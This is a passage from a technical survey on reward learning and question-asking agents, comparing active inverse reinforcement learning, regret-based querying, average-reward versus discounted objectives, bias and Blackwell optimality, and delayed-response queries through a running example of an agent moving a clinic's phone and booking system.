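An agent can also try to learn the reward function for its own sake. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares this aim with that of finding a good policy. The agent picks a starting state and asks an expert to demonstrate what to do from there. Under Reward-EIG ("expected information gain"), it picks the state where a demonstration should give the most information about the reward function. Under PAC-EIG ("probably approximately correct"), it seeks a policy that is very probably less than some tolerance ε worse than the best, so it looks for information about whether its current choice in each state is right, nearly right, or wrong by at least ε(1 − γ).

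The two aims can lead to different questions once the agent knows what to do but not exactly why. Suppose the manager has said that the phone line must stay up. The agent will work at night, and under PAC-EIG it has no reason to ask more. Under Reward-EIG it might still ask whether an outage would cause a loss of 50 or 80 a day, although the answer would not change its plan for the move.

Reward-EIG doesn't weight states by how often a policy visits them, so it can select questions about the interim phase at any horizon. The horizon still affects the selection indirectly, because the model assumes that an expert chooses more reliably when the better action has a larger long-run advantage. A longer horizon makes a demonstration about the booking rule clearer if the rule is hard to change later, but it doesn't change the margin between day and night work on a single day.

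PAC-EIG, which treats all states alike, also takes the phone line into account. With a tolerance of 5, a choice counts as wrong if it loses at least 0.5 at γ = 0.9, or at least 0.005 at γ = 0.999. The wrong choice about the phone line loses 20 or 60 on a single day, so it counts as wrong at every horizon.

Treating all states alike wastes demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues tested a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the possible error in each state by its visitation frequency. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting points, this version found a policy with no shortfall within 50 demonstrations. The unweighted version did noticeably worse, about as well as Reward-EIG, and they attribute the difference to the weighting. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, the methods' results hardly differed. A designer who wants to ask as little as possible therefore has good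 reason to weight by visitation frequency, the factor through which the horizon usually acts. Sorting errors into three classes weakens the horizon's effect, since an error that already counts as wrong doesn't count for more when a longer horizon multiplies it.

A question whose answer changes nothing today may still be useful later. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a user, Alice, whose agent books flights. The agent finds the best flight available, a $7 nonstop, so Alice never notices that she forgot to tell it how much she dislikes flying overnight. The paper's method has her choose between a reward function that would lead to a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead to an $8 daytime flight. Her answer has no value for this booking, because the agent wouldn't book either flight, but next time the cheapest flight might be an overnight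 one. Similarly, an agent that has learned how much the clinic's patients depend on the phone can use that knowledge in a later job.

Mindermann and colleagues choose questions by how much the answers would reveal about the true reward function. With simulated users, 20 questions were often enough to recover it fully. The horizon affects the choice of questions only through the model of the user, which assumes she is more likely to choose a reward function if the resulting behaviour has a high total reward. A long horizon could still hide her interim preferences. If each behaviour she judged ran for years, her answers would depend mostly on the booking rule, and the agent could infer little from them about how much she minds ten days without a phone line.

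### What the agent can ask about at all

Someone has to decide what the questions can be about before any rule ranks them. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot look for preferences that its teacher failed to convey. For example, a person showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The robot detects this omission from the demonstrations and resets its belief about that feature to complete ignorance. It chooses the questions it expects to be most informative about the reward function, so it then asks about distance from people. It also tells the person what to pay attention to when answering.

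In simulation, resetting the beliefs gave results up to 30.8 percent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. Keeping hot coffee away from people is an interim concern because it matters only until the robot puts the mug down. Merker and colleagues add up the features over 21 points of the movement, without discounting, and count nothing afterward. The task therefore includes no steady state that could crowd out the interim questions.

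Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, do the opposite. They want wearable robots, such as powered leg supports, to learn what their users care about. Simulated users compare ways of controlling the device by their overall, settled outcomes, which could include the energy needed for walking. Adjusting to such a device can take more than five hours, but the set-up doesn't represent how unpleasant those hours are, so no selection rule could choose a question about it. Park and Collins also found that leaving out an outcome users cared about made the predictions much worse, while including an irrelevant one did little damage. A designer who isn't sure whether interim harm matters should therefore include it among the outcomes.

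The method in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* values questions by long-run return, but each question only compares two actions the agent could take in its present state. In the middle of the clinic's move, the agent could ask whether to work by day or by night, but it couldn't yet ask about the booking rule if it sets that up only at the end.

### Guarding against the worst case

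All the methods so far average over what the person might want. Regan and Craig Boutilier assume that the agent knows only an upper and a lower bound for each reward, not probabilities. The *regret* of a policy is how much less it earns than the best policy would. The agent works out the largest regret each policy could have under any reward function within the bounds, and chooses the policy for which this is smallest.

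Planning for the worst case does not protect the phone line, because regret is a difference between two discounted returns and so grows with the horizon in the same way. An agent that must choose between day and night work chooses nights, which have a worst-case regret of 20 a day, compared with 60 for days. The worst-case regret for the booking rule is 2 a day. The ratio is ten to one, as it was for the expected gains, so the two are again equal at an effective horizon of about 105 days.

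The agent then asks whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves the range. Regan tests two ways to pick the reward. The first, "halve largest gap", takes the widest range, regardless of the horizon. The clinic's agent would start with daytime work, whose range is 80 wide, and ask about it six times before asking about a booking rule with a range of 2. The second, "current solution", multiplies each range by a visitation frequency, taken from either the agent's own policy or the policy that would outperform it by the most. With this method, the agent asks about the booking rule before daytime work once its effective horizon reaches about 405 days.

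On 20 small random problems with γ = 0.95, the rule that uses visitation frequencies reduced the worst-case regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. It left 68 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards and asked nothing about most states and actions. The rule that halves the largest gap left only 16 percent of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. A rule that ignores the horizon still asks about the phone line, but it also asks many questions that don't improve the policy.

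| Rule | What the chosen question maximises | Does the horizon enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information (Krueger and colleagues) | Gain in expected return | Yes; the booking rule leads from about 105 days |
| Information Directed Reward Learning (Lindner and colleagues) | Information about the difference in return between two plausible policies | Yes, with Gaussian beliefs; from about 205 days |
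| SURE (Zhang and colleagues) | Uncertainty times how readily a state leads to valued states | Yes, but a longer horizon raises the interim days towards the level of the steady state |
| PAC-EIG (Bajgar and colleagues) | Information about which choices are wrong | Through the threshold for an error, and through visits in the weighted version |
| Reward-EIG (Bajgar and colleagues) and Active Inverse Reward Design (Mindermann and colleagues) | Information about the reward function | Only through the model of how people answer |
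| Targeted preference questions (Merker and colleagues) | Information about the reward function | No discounting; only the length of the movement matters |
| Halve largest gap (Regan) | Width of the range for a reward | No |
| Current solution (Regan) | Width of the range times visitation frequency | Yes; from about 405 days |

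## Average-reward objectives: when interim harm does not count

With any discount factor below 1, the ten days of the clinic's move keep some weight, however small. An agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future gives them none, so it is indifferent to whether it asks about the phone line. Although a longer horizon keeps pushing that question down the ranking, the average-reward objective gives the agent no reason to avoid asking it.

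### Equal averages, unequal harm

The gain and the bias, the two main terms in the expansion of a discounted total, describe what a policy π earns in the long run and what it earns on the way there. With E for the expected value and N for the number of steps, they are

gain: g(π) = limit, as N grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_N₋₁] / N

bias: b(π) = limit, as N grows, of E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + … + (r_N₋₁ − g)]

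As before, the right booking rule is worth 2 a day and the wrong one is worth 0. Suppose the clinic does need its phone line.

| Plan | Gain | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Night work, right booking rule | 2 | −220 |
| Daytime work, right booking rule | 2 | −820 |
| Night work, wrong booking rule | 0 | −200 |

The first two plans end in the same system and have the same gain, although one cuts patients off for ten days. Over ten years, the night plan averages 1.94 a day and the daytime plan 1.78. Over N days, the difference is 600/N, which goes to zero as N grows and would do so even if the outage were a thousand times as harmful.

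*Bias Optimality*, by Lewis and Puterman, describes a warehouse manager who wants the lowest average cost. He could order stock however he liked for any finite time, then switch to a good ordering rule, and still achieve the best possible average. In the paper's smallest example, an agent collects a reward of either 100 or 1 before entering the same end state, and both choices are equally good under the average-reward objective.

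*An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (Mahadevan, 1996) makes the same point about policies that all reach a goal but earn different amounts on the way. Their gains are equal, so a program that compares only gain has no reason to choose the one that earns the most. A companion study, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996), examined the learning algorithms of the time. Several provably found a policy with the best average, but none could reliably find one that also earned the most on the way to the goal. Kaelbling (1996), summarising this work, adds that some dynamic programming methods had the same shortcoming.

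The better policy is not especially hard to compute if the agent has an accurate model of its environment. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* splits the calculation into three simple decision problems solved in sequence. Learning the policy from experience is harder, because the agent has to solve at least two nested equations. Mahadevan's algorithm did this for a system that decides whether to admit new arrivals to a queue, and it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that maximised gain alone.

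### The fee vanishes along with the harm

The answer to the phone-line question is worth 10 a day for ten days, or 100 in total, and the manager's time costs 5. Averaged over N days, the answer is worth 100/N and the cost is 5/N. Over ten years, that is 0.027 a day against 0.0014. An agent that averaged over any finite period would ask, because the answer is always worth twenty times the cost, but both averages go to zero as N goes to infinity.

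An agent that maximises gain is therefore indifferent between asking and not asking, so its choice depends on something outside the objective, which could be a detail of the code. If the program asks only when the value of a question is greater than the fee, it never asks about the phone line, because both are zero. If it skips a question only when the value is less than the fee, it always asks. If it breaks ties at random, it asks about half the time.

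But asking alone would not protect the patients, because the agent needs a reason to act on the answer as well as a reason to ask for it. Suppose the tie-break favours asking, and the manager replies that the line must stay up. Daytime work and night work still have the same gain, so the agent remains indifferent between them.

By contrast, if the answer to a steady-state question, such as how to word the reminders, would improve the average by even 0.0001 a day, it is worth more in gain than any finite fee. The agent would then ask the manager every such question, however trivial, and however long each took her to answer. Only a recurring cost would give it a reason not to ask. If the agent asked one question a week forever, at 5 each, the fees would average 0.71 a day and would count in full.

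The fee for asking and the harm both average out to zero only if the designer averages both. If the designer averages the rewards but subtracts a fixed fee from the result, the harm still averages out to zero but the fee does not, so the agent will not ask about the phone line at any positive fee. This is the limiting case of the problem with rescaled returns.

### Bias breaks ties and does nothing else

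The natural fix is *bias optimality*, which means choosing the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. In the clinic, an agent that doesn't ask works at night and has a bias of −220. Asking raises its expected bias by 95, to −125. The 95 is the undiscounted value of the answer, 100, minus the fee of 5. The agent therefore asks, and it also has a reason to do what the manager says.

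The order of the two steps matters because an agent that maximised bias alone would set the clinic up badly. In the table, the plan with the wrong booking rule has a slightly higher bias than the best plan, since bias measures each plan against its own average and this plan's average is low.

Because gain comes first, bias only compares policies whose gains are equal. Suppose taking the phone line down would let the agent copy some old call notes into the new system, worth an extra 0.001 a day for as long as the system runs. Daytime work now has a gain of 2.001 and night work a gain of 2, so the agent works in the daytime even if it knows the clinic needs the line. Asking about the line has no value, because no answer would change the plan. A discounting agent would make this trade only if its effective horizon exceeded about 600,000 days (more than 1,600 years).

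Even a one percent chance of the extra 0.001 would be enough, since it raises the expected gain. If the manager has time for only one question, the agent will ask about the wording of the reminders rather than the phone line. A bias-optimal agent therefore still asks interim questions when it can ask as many as are worth the fee and the interim choice has no lasting effect at all, but real choices often have a small one.

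### The ladder up to Blackwell optimality

Gain and bias are the first two rungs of a ladder. A policy π* is *n-discount optimal* if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

limit, as γ → 1, of (V_γ(π*) − V_γ(π)) / (1 − γ)ⁿ ≥ 0,

where V_γ is the discounted total. Setting n = −1 compares gains, and n = 0 compares biases once the gains are equal. Each higher n separates some policies that still tie. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the ladder is finite: if every policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states, the number of states minus two is the highest n anyone needs.

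The next criterion after bias, n = 1, takes timing into account. Suppose one way of doing the move loses 20 a day for ten days, and another loses nothing for five days and then 40 a day for the next five. Both lose 200 in total, so they have equal gain and equal bias, but the second plan ranks higher at n = 1 because its losses come later. This criterion doesn't help with the phone-line question because n = 0 or n = −1 already settles it.

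A policy at the top of the ladder is *Blackwell optimal*, meaning that it is the best policy at some discount factor below 1 and at every higher one. Blackwell showed that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. It is optimal on every rung, but it is not a compromise between them, because the rungs still apply in order. In the example with the call notes, the Blackwell-optimal plan is to take the phone line down.

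Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, uses Blackwell optimality as the standard for calling a discount factor γ short-sighted. In the "distracting long horizon" example, an agent can either stay put and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step thereafter. Staying is better exactly when ε > γᴴ. With ε = 0.01 and a walk of 1,000 steps, the agent sets out only if its effective horizon exceeds about 218 steps.

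Denis finds it hard to see why anyone would stay, "aside from laziness". That seems right as long as the walk harms nobody. If each step causes a loss of 10, the agent sets out only if its effective horizon is at least about 10,600 steps. The Blackwell-optimal policy is still to walk, and would be at any finite loss per step. By Denis's definition, an agent that stays put at a horizon of 5,000 steps is short-sighted, although it may be giving the thousand harmful steps the weight that the people affected would want.

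The example also shows why error tolerances matter in practice. Denis ran a standard learning algorithm on a small version of it, with an error tolerance of 0.05 and a discount factor barely above the point where walking becomes optimal. In all five runs, the agent settled for the small nearby reward, after an average of about 26 billion steps. Its discounted total was within the tolerance of the best possible, but its long-run average reward was far below the best. With a slightly higher discount factor of 0.85 and a looser tolerance of 0.1, all five runs found the large reward. So an agent can also make the opposite mistake from the clinic's and miss a large, lasting benefit because the discounted totals are close.

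### Learning to break the tie

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, built a learning method that follows the two steps of bias optimality. The program adjusts its policy to raise the gain until further adjustments make almost no difference. It then switches to raising the bias. To keep the gain from collapsing in this second stage, it maximises

bias + β · log(gain − best gain found + 1).

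The logarithm falls steeply as the gain drops towards one unit below the best, and β sets how much this matters.

They tested the method on six environments with between two and seven states, from 1,681 starting points in each. In three of the environments, every policy has the same gain. One of these is a two-by-two grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. All sixteen fixed policies eventually reach the goal and have a gain of zero, but the slowest policy's total reward is nearly 18 lower than the quickest's. A learner that maximises gain has nothing to learn here, because it is already optimal by that measure wherever it starts.

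In the other three environments, the policies with the best gain do not have the highest bias. In the largest environment, policies have biases as high as 15.9, but the highest bias among the four policies with the best gain is −2.5.

With exact calculations, the method did at least as well as discounting with a well-chosen γ, and better than discounting with a γ that was too low or too high. The well-chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across the six environments, and a designer wouldn't normally know them. Because the experiments rescaled returns by 1 − γ, the value that was too high, 0.99999, made the discounted objective so close to the gain that the learner often failed to separate policies that differed only in what happened along the way. The problems were tiny, and the program had exact values for every policy it considered. The program also had no human to consult, so the results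 bear on whether an agent can learn to count interim harm, but not on what it would ask.

Close to the best gain, one unit of gain in the formula is worth about β units of bias, so β works much like an effective horizon. Dewanto and Gallagher started with β at 100 in the environments where gains differ. At that setting, maximising the objective would mean giving up the extra 0.001 a day from the call notes, worth about 0.1, to avoid an outage that does 600 of harm. The approximation is better for the patients than the strict criterion because a large interim harm can outweigh a negligible lasting benefit.

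An agent that learns from noisy experience has the further problem of finding out whether two policies tie. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies, in which the agent knows everything except a number θ. The first policy has a long-run average reward of 2 and gives an immediate reward of 3 from one of the states. The second has a long-run average of 2 + θ and gives no immediate reward. The second policy is better if θ is above zero, and the first is better otherwise. When θ is exactly zero, the averages tie and the immediate reward decides. But no finite amount of data can establish that θ is exactly zero rather than a tiny positive number.

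They prove that this difficulty is general. For any criterion on the ladder, an agent can learn so that its chance of recommending the wrong policy shrinks to zero. It treats policies as tied when their estimated values are close, and slowly tightens the threshold for "close" as data comes in. But it often can't stop at some point and certify, with a chosen level of confidence, that its policy is right. That is possible only if exactly one policy satisfies the *Bellman optimality* equations, which are conditions on gain and bias that a policy meets when no state offers a better action. The condition is the same for gain, bias and Blackwell optimality.

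For the clinic's agent, this means that noise can override the patients. If its estimates of the two averages come out as 2.0003 for daytime work and 2.0001 for night work, an agent that takes them at face value never gets as far as comparing biases. It needs some tolerance for near-ties, as in Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, or it needs to know from the structure of the job that both ways of working lead to the same system. (Their proofs assume that the agent can always get back to any state and try again, which a clinic in the middle of a move can't offer.)

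### A person who cares only about the average

So far, the agent's designer has chosen to use average reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI, 2026) instead uses it to define what the human wants. She prefers one policy to another if and only if its average reward is higher. By this definition, a clinic manager has no preference between the first two plans in the table, so an agent that takes the phone line down isn't neglecting her wishes. The agent would learn nothing by asking her about interim harm, and nobody could fault it for not asking.

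The definition suits the paper's subject, an agent that mistakes a means for an end. In the main example, the human wants the agent to reach a goal with a large reward M, but the agent must first pass through a middle state with a reward of -1. After reaching the goal, it returns to the start, stays there for a long time, and repeats the cycle. The middle state's negative reward does count in the average because the agent receives it repeatedly. If the learned reward function gives the middle state even a small share of the value of what it leads to, the agent stays in that state forever and receives a true reward of -1 at every step.

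Harm that people suffer only once does not affect the average reward. One of the paper's hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting their compulsions for a minute at first, then for longer. If a gentle course and a brutal one both end in the same lasting cure, the average reward is the same for both, so the patient supposedly doesn't mind which she gets. For simplicity, the paper also assumes that only one policy is optimal, which excludes ties like this one.

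Marklund and colleagues do use a quantity that depends on interim reward. The *relative value* of a state is the total amount by which an agent's rewards exceed or fall short of the best average when it follows the optimal policy from that state. This is the optimal policy's bias. By their definition, a reward function confuses means with ends if it blends the true reward with the relative value. They also use relative value to model how people choose between two short stretches of behaviour. In the model, a person adds up the rewards in each stretch, adds the relative value of its final state, and is more likely to pick the stretch with the higher sum.

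Suppose the manager compares recordings of the two ways of doing the move. Both end with the same system, so the relative values cancel. The rewards during the ten days differ by 600, so the model predicts that she will almost certainly choose night work. Yet she is indifferent to the outage when she compares policies. An agent could therefore learn exactly how harmful the outage is from her choices between recordings, and still ignore that harm when it maximises average reward.

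### How often agents maximise the average

Few agents maximize only average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher say that discounted reward is the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning, though interest in average reward is growing. Denis observes that researchers most often set the discount factor γ to around 0.9, usually without explaining why. This is far from the average-reward limit, where γ approaches 1.

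Average reward also tends to suit tasks in which it counts most of the harm. Mahadevan recommends it for cyclical tasks, where what happens in one cycle happens again in the next and so affects the average. It is useless for tasks that end, because if the agent receives nothing after the last step, every policy has a gain of zero. A designer would notice at once that the agent had learned nothing. The clinic's move falls between the two, since it is a one-off disruption followed by years of routine. An agent judged on the average number of appointments kept per day would learn to run the routine well, but a designer could not tell from its score that it was indifferent to the disruption.

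Discounting agents can also give interim harm almost no weight. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that designers commonly choose a discount factor close to 1 to approximate the average reward. At γ = 0.99999, the outage's 600 units of harm come to only 0.006 in rescaled returns, so even a tolerance of 0.01 would hide them.

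## Acting before the answer arrives

So far the clinic's agent has either received its answers at once or delayed the move until they came. Often it can do neither, because the engineers are booked, the ten days have started, and the manager will reply when she gets to her inbox. Each answer is then useful only until a certain date. An answer about the phone line is useful until the move ends, and an answer about the booking rule is useful until the day the agent has to choose a rule, which may be the last day of the move.

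### Which question can wait

Suppose each reply takes five days, the agent can have only one question open at a time, and work continues while it waits. With γ = 0.999 and immediate answers, the phone-line answer was worth nearly 100 and the booking answer 990.

| Asked first | Phone-line answer | Booking answer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone line | Arrives after day 5 and is useful on days 6 to 10: about 50 | Arrives after day 10, as the new system starts: 990 | 1,040 |
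| Booking rule | Arrives after day 10, too late: 0 | Arrives after day 5, five days early: 990 | 990 |

Asking about the phone line first gains 50 and gives up nothing, because the booking answer is worth as much after day 10 as after day 5. This order is better however patient the agent is, with a gain of 24 at γ = 0.9 and 47 at γ = 0.99. It also remains better with slower replies, until the delay reaches just over nine days. If the manager takes seven days to reply, for example, asking about the phone line first gains 10 a day for three days and loses 1 a day for the four days the new system runs on a guess.

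An agent that ranks questions by greedy value of information gets this order wrong. It values each question as if it could ask nothing afterwards, so it values the booking rule question at 990 and the phone line question at 50, and asks about the booking rule first. By the time the reply comes, an answer about the phone line would arrive too late to use, so the agent never asks for it.

Patience alone doesn't explain this. A greedy agent with an effective horizon below about 53 days would ask about the phone line first, but only by luck, since it too ignores the second question. An agent that planned both questions together would ask about the phone line first at any horizon. (If it could put both questions in one message, there would be no order to get wrong.)

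In the original clinic example, the lost 50 is night work that may have been unnecessary. In the version where night work carries a loss of 50 a day and the uninformed agent takes the phone line down in working hours, the patients lose out. The greedy agent leaves the line down for all ten days, with an even chance that the clinic needs it. Asking about the phone line first would end a harmful outage after five days.

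### Why agents rank questions greedily

To find the best question exactly, an agent has to consider every sequence of questions it might ask and every answer it might get. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013) explain in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that analysts and builders of expert systems avoided this by assuming they would perform only one more test, even when they could perform many.

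Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible value if each further observation adds less than it would have added earlier, a property called submodularity. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information for decisions lacks this property, because it can take several observations to justify a change of plan. Even a 63 percent guarantee wouldn't help the clinic's patients, because the greedy order already achieves 95 percent of the best total, and its entire loss comes from the phone-line answer.

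*When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that when several agents share one human, no method of scoring each task separately always picks the right question to answer next. In its example, task A is the most urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer in old records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 percent chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the human can settle it. If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A. If C is waiting too, she should answer B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free to answer C.

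The average loss from ignoring such interactions can be small. Across 864 simulated cases in the same study, a policy that planned each task as if no other task needed the human had a cost 1.24 percent higher than the best possible policy on average, and 21 percent higher in the worst case.

Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, found that greedy selection did well when answers came immediately. In a small grid world, an agent asked two questions about rewards before it moved. Choosing them greedily raised its return by 2.31 on average, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair of questions and 1.60 for random questions. The greedy agent could choose its second question based on the first answer, which made up for its failure to look ahead. It can't do this in the clinic, because the second answer comes too late.

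Cohn also tested a rule for when to ask. The agent picks its top-ranked question and asks it only if some answer would change its next action. Otherwise it acts, then ranks the questions again. This rule raised the value of a single question about where the agent's moves would lead from 0.72 to 0.87, but it did not raise the value of a question about rewards.

In the clinic, the rule would keep the agent from asking anything at γ = 0.999, because the booking question ranks first and its answer wouldn't change the next day's work. To avoid this, the agent would have to first discard the questions that can wait and then rank the rest. On the first day, that would leave only the question about the phone line.

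### What one agent asked as its horizon grew

An experiment in Cohn's thesis also comes close to directly testing how the horizon affects an agent's questions. The agent starts in the corner of a 21-by-21 grid. Two places on the grid give off reward, positive for a goal and negative for a puddle. The agent doesn't know where they are or whether each is a goal or a puddle. It can ask up to five questions, each about what a person would do on a particular square, and it gets every answer before it moves.

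Cohn ran the experiment with discount factors of 0.2, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. One agent chose its questions by greedy value of information. Another used Active Sampling, which means it asked about the square where the right move was most uncertain.

At low discount factors, the greedy agent favoured questions about squares near its starting point. At 0.999, it concentrated on the region around the goal and neglected the puddle. Cohn's explanation is that the penalty for walking too near the puddle on the way becomes negligible compared with the reward for staying at the goal. Active Sampling, which does not account for the horizon, favoured neither region.

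This is the predicted effect, seen in the questions an agent chose, but the evidence is thin. Cohn looked at the questions to explain a performance curve and does not report how many concerned each region. The agent could also ask only five questions, and a small limit like this is one of the conditions under which low-ranked questions go unasked.

The greedy agent was right, by its own measure, to neglect the puddle, because at a discount factor of 0.999 its policies came closer to the best possible return than those based on Active Sampling. At 0.99, Active Sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions. Cohn attributes this to neither method planning its questions as a set.

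### When the steady-state question should come first

If the manager will answer only one question, the greedy calculation is complete. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) notes that the greedy choice among noisy signals is optimal if the present period is the last chance to learn, whatever the payoffs. At γ = 0.999, the clinic's agent should then ask about the booking rule and gain 990 instead of 50. Here the agent doesn't ask about the phone line because it is patient. The slow reply makes this more likely. It halves the value of the phone-line answer, so the booking rule becomes the better question at an effective horizon of 53 days instead of 105.

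The booking question should also come first if the agent has to fix the end state early. Suppose the agent must choose the booking rule on day 5, because the layout of all the transferred appointments depends on it and they can't be rearranged later. If the agent asks about the phone line first, the booking answer arrives five days too late, and the agent gives up 990 to gain 50.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly answers lose their value for language-model agents. They gave agents tasks with a piece of information missing, then supplied it at a fixed point between 10 and 90 percent of the way through the run. The agents could not ask for it. The researchers measured success as the share of tasks an agent completed at least once in three attempts.

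On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks using software tools, timing mattered most when the missing information was the goal. Agents succeeded on 80 percent of tasks when they knew the goal from the start and 40 percent when they never learned it. Success was 78 percent when they learned it a tenth of the way through the run, but only 50 percent when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. Success was 46 percent when agents got it early, 36 percent when they got it halfway through, and 33 percent when they never got it.

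This pattern depends on the kind of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code, agents that learned the goal 90 percent of the way through a run still succeeded 71 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when they never learned it. On TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, the tasks were so hard that it made no reliable difference when agents learned the goal. A clinic's booking rule might be like a goal in MCP-Atlas if everything else depends on it, or like one in SWE-Bench Pro if the agent can change it at the end.

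The experiment shows when an answer about the end product comes too late, but not when an answer about interim harm does. Gulati and colleagues measured task success and wasted work but not harm to people during the task, so an agent that cut off a phone line could still have counted as a full success.

### What to do in the meantime

The clinic's agent could spend the first five days copying old patient records and leave the phone system until the manager replies. The agent would then have the answer before it could do any harm, and it would lose no time.

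Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2012), in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, plan the question and the work together. For each question q, their method looks for the best temporary policy π to follow until the reply comes. It then picks the pair with the highest value:

value(q, π) = c(q) + E[reward until the reply] + E[γ^τ · V*(state at the reply, updated beliefs)]

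Here c(q) is the penalty for asking, written as a negative number, and τ is the number of steps until the reply, which may be random. V* is the highest expected return from the state the agent has reached, given what it has learned from the answer. The temporary policy affects the last two terms because it determines the reward the agent collects while it waits and the state it is in when the reply arrives.

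As with interim and steady-state answers, the reward the agent collects before the reply arrives stays bounded as the horizon lengthens, while V* usually keeps growing. A patient agent will therefore accept a lot of harm during the wait if that leaves it in a slightly better position afterwards.

The method also keeps the greedy assumption. The agent can have only one open question at a time, calculates V* as if it will ask nothing more, and replans after each reply. If the clinic's agent had no harmless work to do first, it would still ask about the booking rule at γ = 0.999 and lose the 50.

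Cohn and colleagues tested the method on an agent that builds a machine from three components, each of which can be one of three types. The agent selects a component and then assigns it a type, which it can't change later, so the job takes at least six steps. Every step until the machine is finished carries a penalty of 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent has ten equally likely guesses about how much the user values each type. At the start it asks which type the user would choose for one component, and the reply takes two steps. Asking adds no penalty of its own.

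Over 180 trials, planning the question and the work together gave the highest average return. That was certain in advance, because the agent had to ask exactly one question at the start, and the method is optimal in that case. The order of the other three methods is more informative:

- An agent that kept to its original plan and chose the best question to fit it came second.
- An agent that asked nothing came third.
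- An agent that always waited for the reply before doing anything came last.

The joint planner asked about a component it was unsure of and assigned the others while it waited. The agent with the fixed plan assigned components in a rigid order, so the most useful answer would sometimes have arrived after it had assigned the component the answer was about. In those cases it asked a less useful question instead. This resembles the clinic's problem, except that here the agent could move the deadline by changing the order of its work.

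Waiting came last because of the particular numbers in this task. Two idle steps add 0.38 in penalties, and at γ = 0.9 they also reduce the value of everything that follows by 19 percent. At γ = 0.999, that reduction would be only 0.2 percent, so a more patient agent would have lost less by waiting. Cohn and colleagues didn't vary the discount factor.

In the clinic, pausing would be well worthwhile if the engineers could start later. A five-day delay would lose at most 10, but the phone-line answer would then be useful for all ten days of the move instead of five, adding about 50.

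Other work can also affect whether an agent should ask at all. In one case from *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, there is an even chance that the missing answer is in the agent's records, and the human is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first and ask only if that fails, so the human answers in 50 percent of cases. An agent with one piece of work left should ask immediately and do that work, so the human answers in 75 percent.

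The study also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, four at a time, with one simulated human between them. If the human was free only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, planning the agents' questions together reduced costs by 11 percent on average compared with planning each task alone. (The result varied widely over the ten sets of tasks.)

However, none of these agents could act on a guess. Each had to find the missing requirement before it could finish, so the drawbacks were delay, searching and interruptions. The clinic's agent can act without an answer while the phone line is down, and the model doesn't account for the harm that would follow.

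### Keeping options open until the correction

The assistant that Turner and colleagues study can't ask anything, and acts on its best guess until the human reveals the true reward function at some later step t. In symbols, the two terms of its rescaled return are

(1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(s_t)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(s_t)]

R̄ is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and s₀ to s_t are the states the assistant passes through. POWER measures how well placed the assistant is when the correction arrives. It is the best rescaled return the assistant could earn from the next step onwards if it knew which candidate was true, averaged over the same candidates.

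At γ = 1 the first term is zero because it is multiplied by 1 − γ, and Turner and colleagues prove that a policy is then optimal exactly when it maximises expected POWER at the time of the correction. A ten-day outage with no lasting effects doesn't reduce POWER at γ = 1, but deleting the clinic's patient records does, because it would make many of the things the manager might want impossible.

If the human has the same chance p of revealing the reward function at every step, the assistant's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. Before the correction, it should act as if each state s gave the reward

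(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V*(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, which is shorter than the original. V*(s) is the average of the best returns available from s under the candidate reward functions.

If p = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, the correction comes after about ten steps on average. One unit of harm that lasts a single step has a weight of 0.9 in the first term and another 0.1 in the second, because V* includes the current step. A loss of one unit per step that no correction can undo lowers V* by 1,000, so it has a weight of about 100 in the second term at every step until the correction comes. At γ = 0.9, the permanent loss would lower V* by only 10 and its weight in the second term would be 1, while the single-step harm would still have a weight of 0.9 in the first.

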